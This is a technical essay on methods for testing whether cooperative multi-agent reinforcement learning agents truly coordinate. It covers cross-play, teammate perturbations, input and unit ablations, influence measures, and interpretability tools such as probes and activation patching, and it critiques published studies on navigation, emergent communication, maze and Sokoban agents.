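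There are some cross-play results on cooperative navigation. In *ELIGN*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained agents with a bonus for being predictable. Each agent learns a model that predicts its next observation from its current observation and action. In one version of the method, the agent earns more when what happens matches its own prediction; in another, it earns more when what happens matches its estimate of what nearby teammates would predict. The agents could see only objects within a distance of 0.5, in a world 2.0 wide.

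To test the agents with unfamiliar partners, Ma and colleagues formed teams of five from different training runs. The table shows the teams' average reward, with standard errors.

| Training reward | All five from one run | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks only | 460 ± 22 | 435 ± 6 |
| Landmarks, plus bonus for matching own prediction | 498 ± 10 | 471 ± 5 |
| Landmarks, plus bonus for matching teammates' predictions | 489 ± 21 | 512 ± 7 |

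Mixing the teams reduced performance by about 5% in the first two cases and not at all in the third. The agents that trained without a bonus did nearly as well with agents from other teams as with their own teammates, so they don't seem to have relied much on conventions specific to one training run.

This doesn't rule out fixed slots in Kamthan's agents, because they observe every landmark at all times, whereas Ma's agents couldn't steer to a fixed slot when the landmark in it was out of sight. Ma's teams also had less coordination for unfamiliar partners to disrupt. Even with partners from the same run, they occupied an average of only about 0.5 landmarks at any moment, although that figure includes travel time. The measures for mixed teams are also inconsistent. The team with the highest reward, 512, also had the largest average distance to the landmarks, 0.43 compared with 0.22 for the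 team trained without a bonus.

### Starts that favour no pairing

Agents that were not trained together may also succeed because of their starting positions. If the three agents happen to start near different landmarks, each can go to its nearest one without a convention or any response to the others.

Ma and colleagues removed this help by starting all the agents at the centre of the map, with the landmarks at random points on a circle around it. Every agent is then equally far from every landmark, so distance doesn't favour any pairing. The agents may still choose different landmarks because their networks differ, because chance sends them in different directions, or because one agent reacts to another's first movement. The table shows average rewards for teams of three.

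| Training reward and view | Ordinary starts | Starts at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks only, limited sight | 139 | 97 |
| With bonus for matching own prediction, limited sight | 156 | 110 |
| Landmarks only, full view | 154 | 150 |
| With bonus for matching own prediction, full view | 162 | 152 |

Ma and colleagues focus on the agents with limited sight. They report that agents with the bonus predict which landmarks their teammates will cover and go to the others, while agents without it head for the same landmark. The results give this little support, because the difference between 110 and 97 is smaller than its standard error of about 14. Both teams lost about 30% of their reward, but they also had to search for landmarks before dividing them up, because landmarks near the edge of the map are out of sight from the centre.

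The claim about prediction has a further weakness. The model that predicts observations is part of the training program, which uses it to calculate the bonus. The agents don't use it when they act. Training with it may have made the agents easier to predict, but that doesn't mean they predict one another.

Agents with a full view lost only 2% to 6% of their reward when they could no longer use distance to divide up the landmarks, so they must have had some other way of doing it. Fixed roles would explain this well, and so would reacting quickly to a teammate's first move, since these agents could observe one another's velocities.

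In Kamthan's task, starting all three agents at the centre could distinguish these explanations. Motionless agents at the same point have the same position and the same view of the landmarks and their teammates, so all three networks receive identical inputs. Any difference in their action probabilities can then come only from their weights. A researcher could place one landmark directly to the left, one to the right and one above, so that three of the five actions each correspond to a landmark, and feed this observation to the networks without running the simulator.

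If each network strongly favours a different landmark, the team has a convention. Swapping the landmarks' slots then shows whether it depends on slots or positions. If the three networks give nearly the same probabilities, roles built into the weights can't explain the team's success, at least in this situation. Three agents rarely occupy the same point, however, so the researcher should repeat the test with teammate positions from ordinary episodes, giving each network the same set.

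Near-ties may also explain some of the failures that Kamthan recorded. For each starting layout, he could calculate the total distance for each of the six pairings and subtract the shortest from the second shortest. If most failures occurred when this difference was small, the agents probably use distance to divide up the landmarks. A fixed-index team should fail about equally often whatever the difference, because it never compares pairings.

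### Parked, delayed and duplicated teammates

*Parking* a teammate resembles the elephants' missing rope, since the partner is present but can't do its usual part. The researcher should place it on each of the three landmarks in turn and keep everything else the same. A fixed-index team will succeed once, and a fully responsive team all three times. If the other two agents rearrange themselves correctly in a share s of the cases that require it, and never fail otherwise, the team's success rate is

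(1 + 2s) / 3

A rate of 60% would mean that s is 0.4, so the agents responded in two cases out of five.

The researcher should record where agents finish as well as whether their paths change. A parked agent is a solid obstacle, so another agent may swerve around it or bounce off it without changing its destination. To distinguish a response to the teammate's observed position from the effect of a collision, the researcher could also report the parked position to the other agents while keeping the real teammate somewhere else. An agent that gives up a landmark because of this false position must be using its observation of the teammate. However, like the agent that followed its partner into penalties, it may not be pursuing the intended goal.

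*Delaying* a teammate is less informative for Kamthan's agents. Covering a landmark earns a reward immediately and doesn't require two agents to act together, so the task doesn't reward waiting. The agents also have no memory, so they can't tell a delayed teammate from one passing through.

Delaying a teammate could be a revealing test for agents with memory. Suppose the landmarks lie on a horizontal line at −0.8, 0 and 0.4, and the researcher holds the agent that usually takes the left one far above the middle. If the other two go to their usual landmarks at 0 and 0.4, the left landmark is 0.8 from the nearest agent. If they cover the left and middle landmarks instead, the uncovered one is only 0.4 from the nearest agent, and the software's formula gives each agent 0.2 more reward per step. Agents that had detected that their teammate wasn't coming could gain by moving left.

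The final success rate could mislead here. If the researcher releases the teammate later, a team with fixed roles will succeed easily, because the late agent will find its usual landmark empty. A team that has adapted to the delay will have to rearrange itself and might run out of time. The researcher should therefore record rewards and positions during the delay as well as at the end.

*Duplicating* a teammate removes the differences between networks and also reveals a convention that cross-play would miss. If every training run gave the first slot to agent one, agents from different runs would coordinate perfectly, but two copies of agent one would still go to the same landmark.

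The most decisive version uses three copies of one network. The copies can't have different roles in their weights, so if they also ignored one another, they would face the 22% ceiling for independent agents with a shared rule. In 100 episodes, they would rarely succeed more than about 30 times. Collisions might add a few successes by pushing an agent towards a free landmark, but a rate of 60% or 70% would be strong evidence that the agents take account of one another's positions.

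A low rate with three copies of agent one would be less conclusive, because agent one may respond well to teammates that behave like agents two and three but badly to copies of itself, with which it never shared a landmark task. A low rate with three copies but good results with parked teammates would be evidence of a mixed policy, in which agents have usual roles but sometimes give them up.

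## Tests that remove information or parts of the network

An ablation removes an input or a part of the network to find out what the agents' behaviour depends on. Unlike parking or replacing a teammate, it does not change the situation the agents face.

### Disabling one group of inputs

On the landmark task, a researcher can sort an agent's inputs into three groups: its own velocity and position, the landmarks, and its teammates' positions. The researcher then freezes the weights, disables one group and reruns the team from the same starting positions.

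The candidate policies depend on different groups of inputs. A fixed-place team needs only its own motion, a fixed-index team needs mainly the landmarks, and a yielding team needs both the landmarks and the teammates.

The inputs relevant to coordination are the four numbers for teammates' positions. If the team still succeeds in 91% of episodes without them, the agents weren't choosing landmarks in response to one another, though they might still have been swerving to avoid collisions. Disabling the numbers for one agent at a time would show whether only one agent adjusts to the others.

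An ablation can also miss an input that the network uses if another input carries the same information. Suppose the landmarks never moved in training, and an agent at position p steers half by a memorised location L and half by its landmark input, which is L − p. The agent steers along ½(L − p) when that input is set to zero, which still points at the landmark. It may arrive on time even though the network normally uses the landmark input at every step. This matters less for the teammate inputs, because almost nothing else in the observation indicates where the teammates are.

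### Zeros, borrowed values and retraining

There are three common ways to disable an input, and they answer different questions.

| Method | Question it answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Set the input to zero | What does this network do when the input is zero? | Training may never have produced that input |
| Substitute values from other episodes | Does the behaviour depend on the input being correct? | The borrowed values may not fit the other inputs |
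| Retrain without the input | Can agents learn the task without this information? | The new team may use a different policy |

Replacing the teammates' relative positions with zeros puts both teammates exactly where the agent is, which almost never happens in training. A fixed-index agent that has also learned to veer away from any teammate that comes too close would then veer constantly and might miss its landmark. If it did, the researcher would wrongly conclude that its choice of landmark depends on its teammates, when only its steering does. Using each input's average value has the same problem, because teammates in random layouts are to the left about as often as to the right, so the averages are also close to zero.

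Values borrowed from another episode avoid this only if the researcher chooses them carefully. An agent near the right-hand edge might receive an offset that places its teammate far outside the square. If everyone's position is spread evenly over the square, this happens in one third of cases along each axis, so 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%, of borrowed offsets describe an impossible position. The researcher can prevent this by borrowing the teammate's location instead of its offset, then recalculating the offset from where the agent is now. The researcher should also borrow a whole path at a time, because a teammate that jumps about at every step would be just as unfamiliar to the agent.

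Replacing an input with borrowed values removes true information and also supplies false information. An agent that yields to teammates, for example, will give up landmarks to teammates that aren't there. The method is therefore a sensitive test of whether an agent uses the input, but it exaggerates how much worse the agent would do without the information.

Retraining a team without an input tests the task more than the original agents. A team whose agents yield to each other could, if retrained without teammates' positions, learn fixed slots and succeed just as often. That wouldn't show whether the original team yielded. The open-loop StarCraft policies and the blind agents in Tessera and colleagues' prediction game were retraining tests. If the original team fails with borrowed values but a new team learns to succeed without the input, the two tests together show that the original team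 relied on information it didn't need.

### Sending information and using it

Much of the evidence on how ablations can mislead comes from research on agents that send each other messages. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguished two properties that researchers had often confused. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and *positive listening* if the messages it receives change its behaviour.

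They trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent chooses one of two, four or eight actions, and a table gives the reward for each combination. Both agents saw a new random table every round. Before acting, they exchanged messages that had no fixed meaning and did not directly affect the reward. The researchers measured signalling by the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, then repeated the training with parts of the system disabled.

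| Training | Two actions | Four actions | Eight actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receivers get a random message instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message outputs | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The messages were informative, since random ones would have scored 0.016 or less. But they were about as informative when no agent could receive them, and average rewards were nearly the same with real messages as with random ones (1.43 and 1.42 in the two-action game). The signalling was a by-product of the network's design, in which the same hidden layers produced both the action and the message. Those layers had learned to sort situations by which action to take, so even untrained message outputs tended to differ between actions.

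Lowe and colleagues also tested listening directly by changing the message in a trained system and recording the receiver's action probabilities. The message had next to no effect in 89.3% of two-action games, 97.9% of four-action games and 99.9% of eight-action games. (Their influence score has an odd scale, since its minimum is about 1.39, 1.79 and 2.30 in the three games instead of zero. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available messages, so the code probably normalised the probabilities incorrectly. Subtracting the minimum leaves average influences of 0.022, 0.005 and zero.)

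Kamthan's agents send no messages, but their movements carry information. An agent that heads left at the start of an episode shows where it is probably going, whether or not its teammates use this information. If a reader can guess each agent's destination early on from a plot, that is therefore evidence only of signalling. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes that the receiver could be ignoring the messages, however informative they are.

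Listening is also a weak criterion. By Lowe's definition, an agent listens if at least one possible message would make it behave differently than an all-zero message would. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this "a relatively weak demand" and adds stricter versions, whereas *Emergent Language* (2024) relaxes it further and counts messages that an agent processes and then disregards. On the landmark task, an agent that swerved round a teammate would count as listening, even if teammates never affected which landmark it took.

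Lowe and colleagues warn against testing for communication by setting messages to zero after training. Networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so performance can drop even if the messages carried nothing useful. They suggest inspecting the weights attached to the message inputs, which requires no test episodes. If all of these weights are zero, the agent can't be listening. But non-zero weights don't show that the agent is listening, as Kamthan's networks illustrate. Their four message inputs are always zero. Each update to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so ordinary training never changes the 4 × 128 = 512 weights attached to these inputs, and they keep their random starting values. Feeding non-zero numbers into the message inputs would therefore change the agents' actions, even though the agents had never received a message.

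### How one agent's action would have changed another's

Averaging over many situations can hide an agent's response to its teammate. Suppose an agent always takes whichever of two landmarks its teammate leaves free, and the near landmark is on the left in half the layouts and on the right in the rest. The agent responds to its teammate every time, but across all layouts, the teammate's choice of "near" or "far" wouldn't predict whether the agent goes left or right. To detect the response, a researcher has to hold the layout fixed and vary only the teammate's choice.

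Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a measure. They take a moment from an episode, replace agent k's action with the others it might have chosen, and calculate agent j's action probabilities in each case. The influence of k's actual action is

influence = Σ p(a | k's actual action) · log₂ [ p(a | k's actual action) / p(a) ]

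The sum runs over j's possible actions a, and p(a) is the probability that j takes action a, averaged over all the actions that k might have taken.

Suppose agent k goes left or right with equal probability, and agent j goes the other way 90% of the time. Averaged over k's choices, j goes each way half the time, so the influence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If k instead goes left 90% of the time, the influence of going left falls to about 0.04 bits, although j's rule is the same. Going right, which k rarely does, has an influence of 1.79 bits. This measure therefore gives low scores to agents whose partners are predictable, as does the measure of influence over time in Tessera and colleagues' audit.

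Jaques and colleagues gave agents an extra reward for influencing other agents in two games where agents gather apples and do best as a group if they restrain themselves. Agents with this reward eventually earned more as a group than agents that could observe one another's actions but received no reward for influence. In one team, the influential agent had learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so its movements revealed apples that its partner couldn't see.

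When the agents could also send messages, an agent's influence was above its own average in less than 10% of time steps. This suggests that researchers should look at the moments of highest influence, because an average of 0.05 bits could mean a negligible response at every step, or a response of 0.5 bits in one step out of ten and none in the rest. On the landmark task, teammates probably influence an agent most when it is about equally close to two landmarks.

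Across 100 training conditions, the agents most influenced by messages also tended to earn the most reward, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that the messages were useful. But the conditions differed in their training settings, and good settings could have made agents both more responsive to messages and better at gathering apples. Jaques and colleagues also acknowledge that one agent can influence another in uncooperative ways. They suggest that influence is arguably necessary for coordination. This is true of two agents carrying an object together, but a fixed-index team covers its landmarks without any influence between agents.

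Kamthan's agents act simultaneously, so one agent's action can't affect another's in the same step. A researcher could instead vary a teammate's position. For each recorded observation, they would move one teammate to, say, 100 locations taken from other episodes and record the agent's five action probabilities each time. This requires running only the network, not the simulation. Leaving out locations near the agent or its route would remove most of the swerving around the teammate. If the teammate's position still influenced the agent's actions, that would be good evidence that the agent takes account of its teammate when choosing where to go.

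### Hiding an opponent

Using an input does not always help an agent. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied contests between simulated humanoid robots. In one, a runner tries to cross a finish line while an opponent tries to block it. The runner had trained for hundreds of millions of steps against earlier versions of its opponent. The researchers then stopped training the runner and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps. The new opponent never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over or otherwise failed in 86% of games.

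To find out why, they hid the opponent from the runner by fixing the opponent's position in the runner's observations at a typical starting value. This avoids the problem with zeros because the runner had seen that value in training.

| Opponent | Runner that sees its opponent loses | Runner with opponent hidden loses |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Trained to exploit the runner | 86% | about 1% |

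The new opponent won by influencing what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this, because opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games. The same input helped the runner against a normal opponent but ruined its performance against the new one.

An ablation can therefore improve performance, and an improvement is just as good evidence as a decline that the agent uses the input. Something similar could happen in the landmark task. Suppose a teammate breaks down 0.35 from a landmark, too far to cover it but closer than anyone else. A yielding agent would keep leaving that landmark to the broken teammate, while an agent that couldn't observe its teammates might go and cover it. A researcher who tested only this situation would find that hiding teammates raises the success rate, and could wrongly conclude that the agents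 had never coordinated.

### Observing, sharing and predicting

Removing teammates' positions shows whether agents respond to one another but not whether they also predict one another. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, separated these in teams of two language models, one controlling a simulated person and the other a robot. The pair carried out 1,000 household tasks, such as moving plates to the kitchen, without exchanging plans. The researchers switched three things on and off in every combination:

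- *Observing* tells each agent what its partner is visibly doing when they are in the same room.
- *Sharing* combines what the two agents know about the locations and states of objects when they are in the same room.
- *Predicting* requires each agent to name its partner's next action before choosing its own.

The table shows the effect of adding each one alone. The first number is the percentage of tasks completed, and the second is the percentage of unnecessary actions.

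| Language model | None | Observing | Sharing | Predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 / 62.3 | 58.8 / 58.5 | 54.3 / 69.6 | 55.0 / 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 / 39.4 | 76.2 / 36.5 | 76.9 / 43.0 | 72.9 / 43.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4 / 44.3 | 81.2 / 33.0 | 79.9 / 38.2 | 76.0 / 43.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3 / 38.2 | 83.6 / 28.1 | 82.2 / 34.8 | 75.2 / 35.0 |

Observing their partner reduced unnecessary work for all four models but hardly changed how many tasks they completed. Changing only what the agents know can therefore improve their coordination without making them much more successful. Sharing mainly saved time, with Gemini and DeepSeek finishing in about a quarter fewer steps. It made the smallest model perform worse unless that model could also observe its partner. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that this model couldn't tell that its partner had moved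 the objects, though they didn't test this directly.

Predicting their partner's actions lowered the agents' success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by between 2.1 and 7.1 percentage points. The agents mentioned their partners far more often in their reasoning, but even the best team predicted the right type of next action only about a third of the time. A more lenient score, which also accepted the action already under way, greatly overstated how well the agents anticipated their partners. The researchers think agents sometimes left a job undone because they expected their partner to do it. In line with this, DeepSeek lost 7.1 points from predicting when it had no other information about its partner, but only 2.4 when it could both observe and share.

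Szlatincsán and colleagues conclude that the gains in coordination came from reacting to the partner, not anticipating it. Their results support this only for predictions made on instruction. A model can still predict its partner when the instruction is off, so the experiment never fully removed prediction. The instruction also came with a list of the partner's possible actions, and observing the partner gave each agent some of what the partner could see. Each combination had only one run, with a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 points on the success rate, so the consistent drop in success when models were told to predict is much more reliable than any single difference of a point or two.

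### Removing internal units

Researchers can also disable parts of the network. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, did this alongside a similar experiment on mice. Two mice separated by a transparent divider received water only if they poked their noses into their ports within 0.75 seconds of each other. After training, 76% of pairs did this more often than chance. The researchers calculated chance by matching one mouse's pokes with its partner's pokes from a different trial, to detect mice that were just following the same rhythm.

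Several behavioural results were specific to cooperation. The mice coordinated less well when an opaque divider hid them from each other, which is equivalent to disabling the teammate inputs. When each mouse could earn water alone, they coordinated no better than chance. They poked slightly more often overall, so a lack of motivation can't explain the difference. *Cooperation recruits corticolimbic projections and induces synaptic change in rats* (Kietzman, Cauchon and colleagues, 2026) also found that cooperation between rats depended on seeing the partner and being familiar with it.

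Jiang and colleagues then silenced neurons in the mice's anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region where activity reflected the partner's location. The mice cooperated less successfully and timed their pokes less precisely. The artificial agents, whose networks had memory, learned a comparable task and developed units associated with two decisions, "hold" and "proceed". Disrupting those units also impaired cooperation.

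Such a loss is evidence about cooperation only if a general impairment can't explain it. The anterior cingulate cortex is also involved in reward, pain and emotion, so a mouse might cooperate less because it cares less about water. An artificial agent that has lost its "proceed" units might not move even when it has no partner to wait for. It is therefore crucial to test the same movements in a task without a partner. If the animal or agent performs normally there, the disruption has affected something needed for cooperation but not for solitary work.

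In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, looked for activity common to both partners. According to UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate*, they found that mice and AI systems both develop similar "shared neural spaces" when they interact. This shared activity may only reflect a common cause, like the lamp in the two-landmark example. Disrupting the activity can show whether social behaviour depends on it, but researchers again need to rule out general damage.

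On the landmark task, the agents' final positions would help to distinguish the two kinds of damage. Suppose a researcher disables the ten hidden units that respond most strongly to teammates' positions, and the success rate falls from 91% to 22%. If those units were specific to coordination, nearly all agents should still reach a landmark, but often the same one as a teammate. If the damage was general and each agent kept its own role, each would reach its landmark only about 60% of the time, since 0.6³ is about 0.22.

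The researcher should also disable random sets of ten units for comparison. If the chosen set were no different from 19 random sets, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of harming coordination more than any of them. Random sets are a lenient standard because many units may do very little. A stricter test is to find other units whose removal makes agents miss their landmarks without making them choose the same landmarks as each other.

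Even a yielding team might have no units that handle only coordination. The network has to combine a landmark's position with a teammate's to compute whether the teammate is closer, and a single hidden unit can take in both. Removing that unit would damage both navigation and coordination. If other units perform the same function, removing it would change nothing.

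## Evidence from inside the network

Removing units from a network shows which of them the agents need. Researchers can also leave every unit in place and read or overwrite the network's activity. This can help show whether something inside an agent represents a target and steers the agent towards it, which behaviour alone leaves open.

A probe is a small model that learns to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. To build one, a researcher records the activity at many moments, labels each moment with the right answer (for instance, the landmark where the agent finished), and trains the probe to predict the label. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each possible answer k a score:

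score_k = w_k · h

Here h is the list of activity values, and w_k is the list of weights for answer k. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. Because the probe can only add up weighted values, its success suggests that the network has already done any harder calculation.

Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal activity in one run with activity from another run to see whether the behaviour changes to match. Suppose an agent goes left in run A and right in run B. The researcher repeats run A but copies in part of the network's activity from run B. If the agent now goes right, the copied part affects its choice. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes patching as a foundational technique for explaining how language models work, and researchers have also used it on agents trained by reinforcement learning.

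### What a probe has to beat

Recovering teammates' positions from one of Kamthan's networks with a probe would not show that the network had learned anything, because those positions are inputs and could be recovered from an untrained network too. With random weights, about half of the 128 hidden units are active at any moment, and each active unit outputs a weighted sum of the inputs. Someone who knew the weights would have about 64 equations for the 14 inputs that vary, more than enough to calculate every position exactly.

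A better target for a probe is something the observation doesn't contain, such as the landmark where a teammate will finish. An agent that predicts its teammates needs this information, but a fixed-index agent doesn't. A probe might still predict this landmark from the positions of the teammate and the landmarks, so the researcher should compare it with several baselines.

| Baseline | What it would mean if the probe did no better |
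|---|---|
| Always name the teammate's most common landmark | The team may have fixed roles, which leave nothing to predict |
| Name the landmark closest to the teammate | The probe may only be reading distances |
| Train the same probe on the raw observation | The answer was equally easy to read from the inputs |
| Train the same probe on an untrained network | Any layer of random units would have made the answer as easy to read |

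The untrained network matters as a baseline because even random units combine inputs in ways that can help a linear probe. The hidden layer of a memoryless network can't contain information that isn't in the current observation, so training can only make information easier to read.

The agent may not use the information a probe finds, even if the probe beats every baseline. Kamthan's networks turn 128 hidden values into five action scores, and only the differences between those scores affect the action probabilities. Five scores have four independent differences, so the hidden values can vary in 124 independent ways without affecting what the agent does. A probe can read information from any of them.

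### Making an agent switch landmarks

To test whether the agent uses the information a probe decodes, the researcher has to change the agent's internal activity while keeping the observation fixed, then check whether the agent goes to a different landmark. The single hidden layer in Kamthan's networks makes this harder.

Copying all 128 hidden values from another run wouldn't show what they represent. The agent's action depends only on those values, so it would act exactly as it did in that run. Adding a fixed vector to the hidden values at every step wouldn't show this either, because it would always change the five scores by the same amounts. The agent might settle slightly to the left of its usual landmark, but it couldn't head for a different landmark wherever that landmark was.

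Instead, the researcher could calculate at every step what the hidden values would be if one teammate were somewhere else, and copy only a small group of them, say ten, into the agent's network. If the agent then went to a different landmark and stopped there, and copying random groups of ten had no such effect, the chosen group would carry much of the teammate's influence on the agent's choice.

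A variation could test whether an agent predicts where its teammates will go. Suppose the agent is heading for the middle landmark while its teammates head for the left and right ones. The researcher finds activity that seems to represent the left-hand teammate's destination and changes it from "left" to "middle". If the agent uses this prediction, it should now go left, where it expects a gap. If the researcher changes it to "right" instead, the agent should have no reason to leave the middle. An edit that only confused the agent would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

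In such a shallow network, though, a represented target is hard to distinguish from a partly computed action. The clearest positive results come from deeper networks, where earlier layers can represent a target that later layers translate into movements.

### A maze network with a movable target

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. The agent, a network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, had trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right corner.

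They first studied its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. Using three distances, such as the distance from the junction to the cheese, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always predicting that it would was 71.4% accurate. The agent's choice between the two destinations therefore depended partly on the maze's layout.

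Mini and colleagues found 11 channels (grids of units that each cover the whole maze) about halfway through the network that tracked the cheese. This alone means little, because the cheese is visible in the network's input. So they replaced the channels' activity with activity from other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely action at the junction in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Moving the cheese doesn't always change the correct turn, so the 40% is a stronger result than it looks. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information that affects behaviour.

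In one experiment, setting a single activation out of 32,768 to +5.5, in a channel that tracks the cheese, often made the agent go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. The edit couldn't send the agent everywhere, and it worked less well for places far from the path to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing any or all of the 11 cheese-tracking channels, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

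This is good evidence for sense (b) of an internalised goal, a represented target that steers the agent. But the same network often ignores the cheese, so finding a represented target doesn't show that the agent always pursues it. Kamthan would need to show both that an internal target steers his agents and that they keep following it when conditions change before claiming that they had internalised the task's goal.

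### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a Sokoban agent whose designers gave it memory but no explicit model of the game. The agent's network runs three rounds of computation before each move.

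Researchers trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction, if any, from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction, if any, in which the agent will next push a box off it. These directions aren't in the observation, because they depend on what the agent does later. The probes did far better than probes trained on the raw observation.

Bush and colleagues then used the probes to change the agent's plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. By adding the probes' weights to the network's activity, they marked squares on the short route as ones the agent would never enter, and marked the start of the long route with a direction. They did the same with routes for pushing a box. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

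| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often for the agent's own route. Their success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five attempts, so at least one set of random vectors in each layer must have worked in most levels. Disrupting the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent take the other one. The box results in layer 3 are more convincing because random vectors almost never worked there.

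Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their evidence that the agent evaluates plans consists mostly of examples in which it appeared to drop a blocked route or find a better one. They also made the agent wait five steps before moving, and the plans they decoded became more accurate during the wait. This evidence is about as close as these studies come to showing an internalised goal in sense (c), an objective used to evaluate options. Kamthan's agents had no memory, so they couldn't benefit from waiting in this way.

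In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read such plans without probes. In a network with the same design, they identified 59 of the 96 channels as carrying parts of the plan. A high value at a square in a "push right" channel, for example, means that the agent will push a box right from that square. The network builds routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps.

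Taufeeque and colleagues edited channels in the agent's network at 10,000 moments and measured how often they could make the agent take a different action. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, but editing the channels for the agent's own movement worked only 53.2% of the time. They explain that the movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was pushing one. An edit can therefore fail because the network wasn't using that information at the time. The editing method also matters, since edits based on probes for the agent's movement worked only 20.7% of the time.

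The researchers also used their account of the mechanism to improve the agent. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and long routes tended to fade before they were complete. When the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. They did most of the analysis on one trained network, but found similar channels and weights in four others.

### A map that was easier to read than to rewrite

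The language model that Arghal and colleagues studied, GPT-OSS-20B, gave more mixed results. They described a grid to it in text, with one symbol per square, and asked it to move to the goal one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from completely open to maze-like.

The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating, mirroring or transposing a grid made no significant difference, and neither did exchanging the start and the goal. This counts against simple habits such as preferring to go up and right, just as moving the landmarks counts against a policy of going to fixed places. Useless keys still drew the model off course. It picked them up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves in those grids took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of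 runs.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes on the activity at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. Given this activity and the coordinates of a square, each probe predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A small neural network was about 70% accurate, whereas a linear probe reached only 39.1% on 11-by-11 grids. The resulting maps usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but often missed walls.

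The prompt contained the whole grid, so a probe's ability to recover parts of it isn't evidence of a goal. The errors in the decoded maps are more interesting because they help explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the mistakes comes from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

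That is plausible, but the 57.9% is hard to interpret without a baseline. On an open grid, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so a move that is wrong on the real grid can easily count as right on a decoded map that misplaces the goal. Comparing the decoded maps with maps blurred at random by the same amount would show how much of the 57.9% comes from chance. Overall, 86.9% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map, so the real grid explained them slightly better. The decoded maps fit better than the real grid when several possible positions were allowed for the agent and the goal, but some improvement was inevitable because this makes more moves count as right.

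The probes could also decode some of the model's future moves. Before the model reasoned, they recovered the first move in 41.5% of runs and the first five moves in 7.3%. Guessing each move at random would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, but this baseline is easy to beat because routes often repeat the same move. After the model reasoned, the probes recovered the first move in 66.5% of runs, while the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%. The model may discard details of the grid once it has selected its next move.

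Arghal and colleagues had less success changing the model's behaviour. They patched in activity from runs where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect. The model's choice of move changed only when they patched all layers at once, either at the text describing the grid or immediately before the answer. Replacing the activity for the grid in every layer is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, so it shows little more than that the model uses its prompt.

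This gap between reading and steering has several possible explanations. The map at the end of the prompt may be a by-product that the model doesn't use. The model may also hold the same information in many places, so that unedited copies outweigh the edited one. Or the researchers may have chosen the wrong kind of edit. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites earlier work in which patching results varied substantially with the metric and method, and Arghal and colleagues describe their patching experiments as preliminary.

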